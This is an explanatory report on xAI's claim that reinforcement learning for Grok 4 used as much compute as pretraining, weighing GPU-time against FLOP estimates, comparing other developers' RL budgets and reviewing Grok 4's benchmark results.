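# xAI's claim that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining

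## What did xAI claim about how Grok 4 was trained?

Grok 4 is a large language model that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released on 9 July 2025. At the launch, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, had used about as much computing power as pretraining, the first and traditionally dominant stage. This was unusual. The research firm SemiAnalysis described AI labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with their spending on pretraining. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about one per cent to the cost of training the first reasoning models.

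### The terms

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make the kinds of attempts that earn reward more likely. Developers call a reward verifiable when an automatic check can determine it, such as checking a maths answer or running tests on a program.

A training problem might be "How many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly?", to which the answer is 24. In one RL step, the model might write eight separate solutions, each of which can run to thousands of tokens, with three ending in 24 and five in some other number. A program checks only the final number and gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.375, so in a common version of the method each correct solution scores 0.625 above the average and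 each wrong one 0.375 below it. The algorithm then slightly changes the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong solutions less so. Training repeats this over a large stock of problems. The problems need checkable answers but not worked solutions. They must also be suitably difficult, because if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the step.

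Test-time compute is the computing power a finished model uses to answer a question. The model uses more of it when it reasons for longer or makes several attempts in parallel. The developer pays for training once, but test-time compute costs money each time the model is used.

There are two common ways to measure training compute. One counts FLOP, the single arithmetic operations that the chips carry out. The other counts GPU-time, the number of chips (GPUs) multiplied by the hours they were in use. Utilisation links the two, being the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job actually achieves:

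FLOP = number of chips × seconds in use × peak operations per second × utilisation

For Grok 4, equal compute for RL and pretraining could mean equal GPU-time or equal FLOP. With equal GPU-time, RL can still perform far fewer FLOP, because it usually runs at lower utilisation than pretraining. The model has to write its solutions token by token, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. For example, a thousand chips running for ten hours use 10,000 GPU-hours whatever they are doing. If each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, they perform about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation but a quarter of that, 3.6 × 10²¹, at 10 per cent.

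### The livestream

Musk and several xAI researchers presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on a Wednesday night, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. The main remarks on training came near the start and took less than two minutes, judging by the timings in BriefRead's video summary, *Elon's xAI STUNS With Grok 4 'Smartest AI In The World'*. Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025) comes with an automatic transcript that numbers the speakers instead of naming them and garbles technical words. For example, "RL" appears as "area", and Colossus, xAI's computing cluster, appears as "clauses". Press reports clear up most of the doubtful passages.

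Musk spoke first, saying that xAI had increased training by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which made "100 times more training than Grok 2". *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) attributes this line to Musk, but *Musk's Grok-4 Crushes Benchmarks, Beats OpenAI & Google in RL* (Analytics India Magazine) attributes it to Tony Wu, a co-founder of xAI. The transcript suggests that Musk said it. The line has the same speaker number as a later remark about wanting to be alive to see what AI brings, and *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) attributes that remark to Musk.

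Wu then qualified the figure by distinguishing two types of training compute. Wu said the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3 had been in pretraining, and from Grok 3 to Grok 4 xAI was "putting a lot of compute" into reasoning and RL.

Jimmy Ba, another co-founder, gave a longer account of the same history. While training Grok 2, the team found that careful work on data, infrastructure and algorithms would let it scale up pretraining about tenfold. xAI built Colossus for that purpose, at first with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the result was Grok 3. The team then found that if it collected verifiable rewards, it could train the pretrained model to reason through a problem and correct its own mistakes, which produced Grok 3's reasoning version. For Grok 4, Ba said, xAI asked what would happen if it used the whole expanded cluster, "all 200,000 GPUs", for RL, with ten times more compute than any other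 model had received at that stage.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that xAI built Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Two months after the Grok 4 launch, they counted roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips there, along with about 30,000 of the newer GB200s. The cluster Ba described was therefore real and about the size he stated. Nobody on the livestream said how long xAI used all of it for RL.

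Wu later said that Grok 3 could use tools such as web search only by generalising from what it had learned for other purposes, whereas xAI had included tools in Grok 4's training. Musk said that Grok 4 used version six of the company's "foundation model", meaning the pretrained model it was built on, and that version seven would finish training within weeks and then go through RL.

### The chart

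The claim that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining comes from a slide that xAI showed during these opening remarks. The slide is a bar chart of training compute for successive Grok models, with pretraining in white and RL in orange. Grok 4's white bar is the same height as Grok 3's, so the chart shows no increase in pretraining compute between the two models. The orange for Grok 4 is about as large as the white. The vertical axis has no numbers or unit.

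In *xAI's Grok 4*, Lambert (2025) interprets the slide as showing a tenfold increase in RL compute over Grok 3's reasoning version, but warns against treating the plot as precise. Ord writes only that the chart suggests xAI had reached the level of pretraining. This caution is reasonable because the slide has no scale and may be a schematic rather than a plot of measured quantities.

If the bars are nonetheless roughly to scale, Musk's "100 times" cannot refer to total training compute. Call Grok 3's pretraining compute P. Grok 4 used P for pretraining and P for RL, or 2P in total. Grok 3's reasoning version used a tenth as much RL compute, for a total of about 1.1P. The total therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8 from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and about twentyfold from Grok 2, which used about 0.1P, to Grok 4. One gets Musk's figure only by multiplying the tenfold growth in pretraining by the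 tenfold growth in RL, which are separate quantities. Wu's remark about two types of compute points to this reading, but some coverage missed it. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, for example, reports that Grok 4 used over ten times the processing power of its predecessor, rather than about 1.8 times.

### The written announcement

xAI published a written announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), on the same day. In it, xAI wrote that while working on Grok 3's reasoning version it had noticed trends suggesting that it could scale up RL a great deal, and that for Grok 4 it had used Colossus to run RL "at pretraining scale". This wording is looser than the chart, because two training runs that need the same class of cluster can be described as the same scale even if one uses several times the compute of the other. Neither the announcement nor the reported remarks from the livestream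 plainly state that RL and pretraining used equal compute. The closest statement is a post on X by Jiayi Pan of xAI, quoted by Analytics India Magazine: "With Grok-4, RL is the new pre-training".

The announcement contains three further claims about training.

The first is that new infrastructure and algorithms raised the compute efficiency of training sixfold. xAI did not define compute efficiency. Better infrastructure may raise utilisation, so that the same GPU-time yields more FLOP. Better algorithms may instead let the model reach a given level of performance with fewer FLOP, without changing the number of FLOP per GPU-hour. xAI did not say how much of the gain came from each, so outsiders cannot use the sixfold figure to convert GPU-time into FLOP.

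xAI also wrote that it had collected a large amount of new verifiable training data, extending it from "primarily math and coding data to many more domains". It did not name the domains or describe how it checked answers in them. In mathematics, a program can compare two numbers, as in the example of 360. A question in law or medicine seldom has an answer that a program can check so simply, and the quality of the reward depends on how the developer gets round this.

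Finally, xAI reported that performance rose smoothly over the course of the RL run, which took more than ten times the compute that "had been used previously". The phrase does not specify whose previous use it refers to. In context, directly after the passage on Grok 3's reasoning version, xAI's own earlier RL is the natural reading, and The Information reported the figure in that sense, as ten times the computing power that xAI had spent on RL for Grok 3. Ba's comparison on the livestream was with other companies' models. A factor of about ten in fact came up in several different senses:

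| Source | What grew about tenfold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, on the livestream | "Training", at each new generation | The previous Grok model |
| Ba, on the livestream | RL compute | Any other model |
| The slide, as Lambert reads it | RL compute | Grok 3's reasoning version |
| Written announcement by xAI | Compute in the RL run | What "had been used previously" |
| Musk, on Grok 4 Heavy | Test-time compute | Grok 4 |

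The last row covers a different product, Grok 4 Heavy. This version of Grok 4 runs several agents in parallel and compares their answers, so it uses extra compute to answer questions after training has ended.

The comparisons with Grok 3 and with rival models can both be true only if the largest RL run at any other company was about the size of xAI's run for Grok 3. xAI was in no position to know this, because other developers keep such figures confidential. Ord points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes when it published the training curves of its first reasoning model. xAI could measure its own earlier run exactly, so the comparison with Grok 3 is better supported. The claim about rivals is best treated as an estimate that xAI did not explain.

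### What xAI did not disclose

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* notes that xAI launched the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its testing, and without details of its architecture, training methods or datasets. For the question of parity, the important omissions are these:

- the size of the model, on which the number of FLOP per token depends;
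- the length of the RL run, and how many of the 200,000 chips worked on it at any one time;
- the total FLOP or GPU-time of either stage;
- the utilisation that xAI achieved in each stage;
- the number of problems, of attempts per problem and of tokens per attempt;
- whether "version six" was the pretrained model already used for Grok 3 or the product of a new run of similar size.

Outsiders have tried to fill some of these gaps, but they mostly disagree. For the number of parameters, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives 1.7 trillion without a source, Lambert repeats a rumour of 2.4 trillion, and Thompson (2025), in *xAI Grok 4*, guesses about 5 trillion. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours in total, but it based this figure largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague".

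Total GPU-time depends on the length of the run, which xAI has not disclosed. A cluster of 200,000 chips accumulates GPU-time twice as fast as the 100,000 that Ba mentioned in connection with pretraining. If xAI used the whole cluster for RL, it needed only half as many days to match the GPU-time of a pretraining run on the original 100,000. If it used the full cluster only for the last few weeks of a smaller run, Ba's description would still be accurate, but the total would be much lower. xAI has also never stated which quantity the chart's bars represent. If they represent GPU-time, the RL stage could have involved far less arithmetic than the pretraining stage.

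## Did reinforcement learning really use as much compute as pretraining?

Reinforcement learning (RL) may have used as many GPU-hours as pretraining, since xAI had enough chips for that between the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4. It is much less likely to have used as many FLOP. RL performs fewer operations per GPU-hour, and making up the difference would have occupied the whole cluster for most of that period or longer. Both judgements depend on estimates of how long xAI trained and how fully it used its chips.

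### Combining xAI's claims

xAI said that RL compute grew tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4, and its chart shows RL reaching the level of pretraining. Both can be true only if RL for Grok 3 had already used a tenth as much compute as pretraining.

A tenth of pretraining compute would have been a high share for RL in Grok 3, which was released in February 2025. DeepSeek had released R1-Zero a month earlier. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's RL took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. If Grok 3 had the same share, a tenfold increase would have brought Grok 4's RL to 37.5 per cent of pretraining, and total compute would have grown by a factor of only 1.3, not the 1.8 that the chart implies. xAI had far more chips than DeepSeek and may have given RL a larger share, so its claims are compatible, but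 the tenfold increase does not by itself imply parity.

The evidence that RL used as much compute as pretraining is therefore mostly the chart, and Lambert treats exactly equal compute as only a possibility. Lambert argues that even equal compute would not mean RL was close to its limit, since labs were still making rapid gains with it.

### Why RL does less arithmetic per GPU-hour

In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once, using the parameters it loads from memory for all of them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes solutions one token at a time. The chip has to read the parameters again for every new token, and it is idle much of the time while they load.

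Developers reduce this waste by generating many solutions at the same time. But each solution needs its own working memory, which grows with the length of the text. Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens or more per solution, which limits how many solutions fit on a chip.

Large models make the problem worse. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with the rumoured 2.4 trillion parameters would need more than two such servers just to hold its parameters, and the chips would have to exchange data over the slower links between servers. Peak FLOP per second is a poor guide to how chips perform on this kind of work. The Inference Performance Index, a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, also compares chips by their memory and the communication between them.

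In the RL setup that Khatri and colleagues describe, some GPUs generate solutions while others use the scored solutions to update the model. Either group may have to wait for the other. In their experiments, the best design kept the generators running continuously and sent them new parameters as soon as an update was ready. This design needed less compute than the standard one to reach about the same final performance, because fewer GPUs sat idle.

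A rough calculation shows how the two parts combine. By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, and six when it trains on the token. A token that the model first writes and then trains on therefore costs eight. Suppose that training runs at 40 per cent utilisation and writing at 5 per cent:

- writing takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of time;
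- training takes 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 units of time;
- overall utilisation is 8 ÷ 55, or about 15 per cent.

Generating text accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but nearly three quarters of the time. Overall utilisation is therefore a little over a third of the 40 per cent assumed for pretraining. If utilisation during generation is 2.5 per cent instead, the overall figure falls to about 8 per cent, or a fifth of the pretraining rate. These inputs are illustrative because xAI has not published its own figures.

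### Converting GPU-time into FLOP

By Ba's account, Grok 3 came from the first 100,000 H100s in Colossus. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. xAI has not said how long the run lasted, but three months is a reasonable guess, and 40 per cent is the middle of the range that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. This gives:

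100,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 2's training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Musk said that Grok 3 used ten times as much. Together, these give an independent estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, which matches the earlier figure.

Three months on 100,000 chips is 216 million GPU-hours. If RL for Grok 4 used the same number of GPU-hours at a fifth to a third of pretraining's utilisation, it would have used between 6 × 10²⁵ and 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On these assumptions, xAI could have drawn equal bars for GPU-time even though RL used only a fifth to a third as many FLOP as pretraining.

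The range could be wider. In estimating two Chinese developers' spending, Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining. For RL they give 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, without explaining the difference. The table uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. Its last column shows how long xAI would have had to run RL on all 200,000 chips to match pretraining in FLOP.

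| Assumption about RL utilisation | RL FLOP at equal GPU-time, as a share of pretraining | Days on 200,000 chips to reach equal FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Denain and Wu, main text | 44% | 103 |
| A third of the pretraining rate | 33% | 135 |
| A fifth of the pretraining rate | 20% | 225 |
| Denain and Wu, appendix | 14% | 326 |

Matching pretraining's GPU-time would have taken 45 days of RL on the full cluster. This was feasible, since xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4 142 days apart. Matching pretraining's FLOP would have taken at least 103 days, and more than 142 days in two of the four cases. RL could have started before Grok 3's release, but xAI also needed chips to serve its users and to pretrain version seven of its foundation model, which Musk said was weeks from completion.

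xAI could have narrowed the gap by making RL more efficient. It claimed a sixfold gain in compute efficiency, and if most of this came from higher utilisation in RL, equal FLOP would have been within reach. xAI did not say that it did.

### Do API prices reveal the ratio?

xAI's prices for outside developers offer another clue. For both Grok 3 and Grok 4 it charged $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. Reading resembles pretraining, because the chip can process the tokens together, while writing resembles the slow part of RL. The arithmetic per token is about the same, and xAI pays for GPU-time whatever the chips are doing. If its prices follow its costs, writing runs at about a fifth of the utilisation of reading.

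RL as a whole would still run at more than a fifth of the pretraining rate, because it also includes training on the solutions. If writing runs at 8 per cent utilisation (a fifth of 40) and training at 40 per cent, writing takes 25 units of time and training 15, so overall utilisation is 20 per cent, or half the pretraining rate.

Providers may also set prices by custom more than by cost. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists a coding model at $0.50 for reading and $2.50 for writing, and a faster, equally intelligent variant at $3 and $15. Providers usually speed up a model by serving fewer requests at a time on each chip, which should raise the cost of writing more than that of reading. Yet Cursor charges five times as much for writing as for reading for both versions. API users also expect quick replies, whereas an RL system can favour total output over speed. The prices support the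 view that RL performs fewer FLOP per GPU-hour, but we can't tell from them whether the ratio for Grok 4 was a half or a fifth.

The identical prices of Grok 3 and Grok 4 are somewhat more useful as evidence about pretraining. They suggest that the two models are of similar size and may share a pretrained model, which would explain why their white bars on the chart are equally tall.

### Epoch AI's estimate

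Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, and calculates a cost of $490 million from that figure. It based its estimate of the hours on what was known about Grok 3's training and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up.

Epoch estimated the cost in two ways. One multiplies the number of chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. The other adds the cost of electricity to the value that purchased chips lose during the run. Both give $490 million, but they start from the same estimate of the training run, so their agreement supports the price per chip-hour, not the number of chip-hours.

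The estimates of FLOP and hours are hard to reconcile. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 246 million hours would allow 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A total of 5 × 10²⁶ therefore implies 57 per cent utilisation, above the 30 to 50 per cent that Epoch considers typical and far above what it assumes for RL. xAI may have done much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which would explain the discrepancy because the chip is twice as fast at that precision. The implied utilisation would then be about 28 per cent. Epoch's summary of the estimate gives neither a number format nor a utilisation rate.

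The GPU-hours also don't fit the calculation above. If pretraining took 216 million of Epoch's total of 246 million, only 30 million remain for RL, or 14 per cent of pretraining's GPU-time. If xAI instead divided the total equally, each stage had 123 million, and pretraining lasted only about 51 days on 100,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would have used 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, not 3 × 10²⁶. At least one of these must be wrong: Epoch's total, the assumption that pretraining lasted three months, or the assumption that both stages used equal GPU-time.

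Subtracting Grok 3's compute from Grok 4's gives an estimate of RL's share that depends on which figure is used for Grok 3. Epoch AI gave 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which leaves 4 × 10²⁵ for Grok 4's RL, about 9 per cent of pretraining. The web page *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces later data from Epoch, lists Grok 3 at 10²⁶·⁵, or 3.2 × 10²⁶. That leaves 1.8 × 10²⁶, or nearly 60 per cent. The uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the difference between them. Even Epoch AI's "Confident" estimates have 90 per cent intervals that extend from a third of the stated value to three times it.

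Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of what RL cost. Cost is proportional to GPU-time, so if the two stages used equal GPU-time, RL cost about $245 million, half of the $490 million total. As recently as January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company's spending on RL was small, in an essay quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*.

### RL at other developers

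According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training (all training after pretraining) before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. RL remained a small part of total training compute in the early reasoning models that have public compute figures, but it took a larger share in later models from Cursor.

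| Model | RL compared with pretraining | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% | FLOP, estimated from the number and length of attempts |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% | FLOP, estimated from disclosed GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | FLOP, an outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | Height of bars on a chart without a unit |
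| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Over 100% | All post-training |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | About 570% | All training that Cursor added to its base model |

Microsoft's figure is so low because its RL run had only 90 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems. At an assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt, this comes to about 460 million tokens. Epoch AI cautions that both Microsoft and Nvidia had first trained their models on solutions written by other reasoning models. Their good results with little RL therefore do not show how much RL a company needs when it has no stronger model to copy.

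Ege Erdil, an outside analyst, estimated that DeepSeek used 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own figure for R1-Zero, a model trained from the same pretrained base. DeepSeek reported 100,000 H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero's RL, which could provide at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP even at full 16-bit speed. R1 had further training, but at realistic chip utilisation the estimate still looks several times too high. The estimates for Grok 4 could be just as far off, and xAI hasn't disclosed comparable figures to check them.

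Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled up RL twentyfold on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a Cursor graphic that attributes about 85 per cent of the total compute to Cursor's own additional training and RL. The newsletter *Model Drop* describes the same 85 per cent as RL and post-training, which is too narrow because Cursor also continued the model's pretraining. Cursor's written account does not separate the compute for continued pretraining from the compute for RL, so RL's share could be well below 85 per cent.

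These high ratios partly reflect small base models. *Power & grid demand* lists Composer 2.5 at a total of 10²⁵·⁶ FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁵. The 85 per cent that Cursor added would be 3.4 × 10²⁵, leaving 6 × 10²⁴ for the base model, about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4's pretraining. If xAI did spend as much GPU-time on RL as on pretraining, its RL run used roughly two to three times as many FLOP as everything Cursor added to Composer 2.5, even though Cursor's ratio was far higher.

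## Did the benchmark gains justify the extra compute?

The benchmark gains only partly justified the extra compute. Grok 4 was level with or slightly ahead of the best public models of mid-2025. That was a big improvement for xAI, but a small lead given its claim to have used ten times more RL compute than any rival. Grok 4's best-known score, 44.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, depended heavily on tools and parallel agents. Nobody outside xAI can say how much of any score came from the additional RL, because xAI did not release a version of the model trained with less of it. The Grok 4 results all date from July and August 2025, and newer models have since scored higher.

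### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote to test AI models at the limits of academic knowledge. According to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, the questions range from the classics to quantum chemistry, and some include images.

In the livestream transcript from Metacast, Wu explains how xAI raised its score. Accuracy began in single digits and rose with training compute until the model could solve about a quarter of the problems without tools. Tools such as web search and a code interpreter raised this to about 40 per cent. Running several agents in parallel, as Grok 4 Heavy does, took it past 50 per cent, but only on the questions without images. Scores on the full set were lower, which Wu attributed to the model's poor understanding of images.

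| Configuration | Full set | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 without tools | 25.4% | About a quarter |
| Grok 4 with tools | 38.6% | About 41% |
| Grok 4 Heavy with tools | 44.4% | 50.7% |

Heavy scored 44.4 per cent with tools on the full set of questions, although one source reports otherwise. The caption on xAI's full-set chart reads "with Python and Internet tools". heise online's *Grok 4 is coming* reports that the launch video gave the larger model more than 44 per cent with tools, and Superhuman AI's *Grok 4 is here* matches the figure to the full set. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Heavy achieved the score without tools.

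Only the rise from single digits to 25.4 per cent isolates the effect of RL training. That gain of at least 15 percentage points did not all come from the extra compute, because Grok 3's reasoning version had already received about a tenth as much RL. Wu did not say what Grok 4 scored when its run reached that amount. If accuracy rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and the curve covered two such increases, the second would account for half the gain.

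The 13 points from tools are harder to attribute. Wu said that including tools in Grok 4's RL had made it much better at using them than Grok 3. Rivals' scores fit that account, since tools added about 5 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4 for OpenAI's o3. But the companies did not all use the same tools, and a web search can also turn up the answer to a question. Heavy often found published solutions online when Epoch AI tried maths problems on it.

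Parallel agents added about 6 points on the full set and 10 on the text-only questions. Musk estimated that they used roughly ten times as much test-time compute.

Without tools, Grok 4 was less than 4 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 21.6 per cent. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4 24 per cent, then the highest score it had recorded. That was 1.4 points from xAI's own result without tools, a difference that could easily be chance on 2,500 questions, though some commentators contrasted it with the 44.4 per cent. xAI's figure for Heavy had less outside support. Scientific American noted that xAI's results had yet to appear on the exam's own leaderboard.

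### Tests by outsiders

Several groups tested Grok 4 within weeks of its launch. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tested it on the foundation's own puzzles. MathArena, a project described in *MathArena* (2025), tested it on recent mathematics competitions. xAI paid Epoch AI for a broader study of the model's mathematical ability, *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, but Epoch kept full editorial control. Yupp, a website where people compare models' answers, ranked it by user preference.

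| Test | Grok 4 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 15.9% | Claude Opus 4: 8.6% |
| School maths contests, composite | 88% | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini: 85% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 14% and 12% in two runs | o4-mini: 19% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 12%, or 21% with a changed prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro came first |
| Yupp user ranking | 66th | Grok 3 ranked higher |

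ARC-AGI-2 provides the best evidence of a large gain. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern, and the model must work out the rule and apply it to a new case. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, told Scientific American that xAI had approached the foundation with a score, which the foundation then confirmed on puzzles xAI had never seen, so Grok 4 could not have memorised the answers. xAI could still have trained it on puzzles of the same kind, in which case the score would partly reflect practice.

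Grok 4's lead in school contests was much smaller. Epoch's composite combined two American competitions, AIME and HMMT, with a set of practice papers for AIME. MathArena tested the models on the first two and Epoch on the third. There were 105 problems, so a 3-point lead is about three problems. Epoch's reviewer found that Grok 4 beat its rivals by carrying out longer calculations more reliably rather than by finding cleverer methods. One HMMT problem, which no model had solved before in MathArena's tests, concerns a line through two random points in a regular hexagon. The official solution builds up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon, while Grok 4 set up coordinates and evaluated a quadruple integral.

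Epoch's reviewer also called some of xAI's launch charts misleading. They included AIME and HMMT scores that Grok 4 achieved by running Python code, although contestants have to solve the problems by hand. One AIME problem asks how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can check all 387 million triples. Without code, Grok 4 found the answer in 2 of 100 attempts.

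FrontierMath is a collection of harder, unpublished problems, from advanced undergraduate to early research level. Grok 4 scored below o4-mini but above every other model that Epoch had run, and it solved six problems that none of them had. The comparison with o4-mini is imperfect because OpenAI, its developer, has access to FrontierMath problems that other developers lack, and because Epoch capped each attempt at 100,000 tokens, a limit that models were increasingly hitting. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, and other models had already solved that problem.

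### Proofs and everyday use

xAI's figures for proofs differ widely from the independent ones. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy scored 61.9 per cent on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but its own staff graded the solutions and it published little about how. xAI told Epoch that Heavy had reliably solved three of the six problems and sometimes earned most of the marks on two harder ones. Epoch's reviewer read the best solutions to those two and found errors in both. In one, about distributing cupcakes among people with different tastes, Heavy proved only that a fair division exists if the cupcakes can be cut, but the problem requires them to stay whole.

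MathArena used a stricter procedure for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two judges independently graded each solution against a common marking scheme without knowing which model had written it. The contest took place the week after Grok 4's launch, so its problems could not have been in the training data. For each solution it submitted, every model tested wrote 32 attempts and judged a knockout tournament between them to choose the best. MathArena used this method because the method had almost doubled performance on proofs in its earlier work. Outside developers had no access to Heavy, but Epoch's reviewer thought the tournament should roughly approximate how Heavy works.

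Grok 4 earned 12 per cent, or about 5 of the 42 available marks. Most of its attempts gave only a final answer. xAI then supplied a short prompt that it had used in training, which produced longer solutions and raised the score to 21 per cent, but no solution earned more than 3 of 7 marks. After unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard, Musk called the feat "borderline trivial", a remark that *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* contrasts with Grok 4's initial 12 per cent.

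These bare answers are consistent with what is known about the training. A program that checks the final number gives the same reward to a sound argument and a lucky guess, so this kind of RL does little to teach a model to write proofs. The jump from 12 to 21 per cent also shows that a change of wording can shift a score by more than the 3-point gap between Grok 4 and its rivals in school contests.

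User rankings of Grok 4 disagree. It placed 66th on Yupp, based on about 6,000 real uses. Yupp suggested that slow replies had hurt the model, but GPT-4.5, which was also slow, ranked first. On LMArena, a larger site of the same type, Grok 4 came third overall, according to Futurism's *Leaderboard of Legends*. Users can prefer a model for its speed or tone, so neither ranking is a good measure of what RL added to Grok 4's reasoning.

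### Too much training for exams?

One explanation for the uneven results is that xAI aimed its RL at questions that resemble exams. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made this case soon after the launch, and Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) borrows the phrase "exam-shaped questions" from him. An exam question is complete, has one right answer and can be answered without knowing the person who set it. RL with verifiable rewards needs problems like this, so a model can improve a great deal at them and much less at vague or open-ended work. Mowshowitz argued that xAI had wanted to call Grok 4 the world's smartest AI and had put much of its RL into questions that would support that claim, though he did not accuse the company of cheating.

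In one small test reported by Every, the physicist Casey Handmer gave Grok 4 questions in which the reasoning mattered more than the answer. He found that it routinely handled Physics Olympiad problems but lacked the insight that physics depends on. He also thought that o3 and Claude 4 did slightly worse, so the result is weaker evidence against xAI's extra RL. If all the leading models share this shortcoming, the extra RL failed to fix it but did not cause it.

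Lambert called Grok 4 "a bit benchmaxxed and overcooked", meaning over-tuned to do well on benchmarks, but also a major technical achievement. In Lambert's own trials, Grok 4 gave up when asked to rank the stations on a Californian railway line by their distance from a McDonald's, while o3 produced a plausible attempt. But when asked to list two years of Lambert's articles by topic, Grok 4 found far more of the correct links than OpenAI's Deep Research, a product built for such searches.

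Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, two mathematicians hired by Epoch, had a similar experience. They found Grok 4's proofs inadequate for research, and Naskręcki described its reasoning as often "full of gaps". But both were very impressed by how well it searched the mathematical literature, and Naskręcki considered making it his first choice for literature searches. xAI had trained the model to use search tools, so some of RL's benefit may be in tasks that the launch benchmarks did not cover.

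### Was it a sign of diminishing returns?

Some commentators argued that if xAI had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining and gained only a narrow lead, further RL would probably bring even smaller gains. Epoch AI's reviewer was more cautious, calling Grok 4 a "clear—but incremental" step forward for a great deal more RL. The reviewer concluded that RL as practiced in 2025 would need much greater scale, or different methods, before a model could do a mathematician's job.

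If xAI's chart is roughly to scale, total training compute grew by a factor of only about 1.8. The pessimistic reading depends on comparing the change in the whole model's performance with the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute alone. The fair comparison is with what xAI would have gained by spending the same compute on more pretraining, which nobody knows. Lambert considered more pretraining the less promising choice at the time, because GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had built mainly by scaling up the model, had shown that size alone was not the way to make progress in the short term.

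xAI may also have used its compute less well than a more experienced developer would. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes this criticism in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, saying that xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result". The same article suggests that Grok 4 may have lacked improvements in algorithms that other labs were paying for. On this view, the modest gain reflects on xAI more than on RL.

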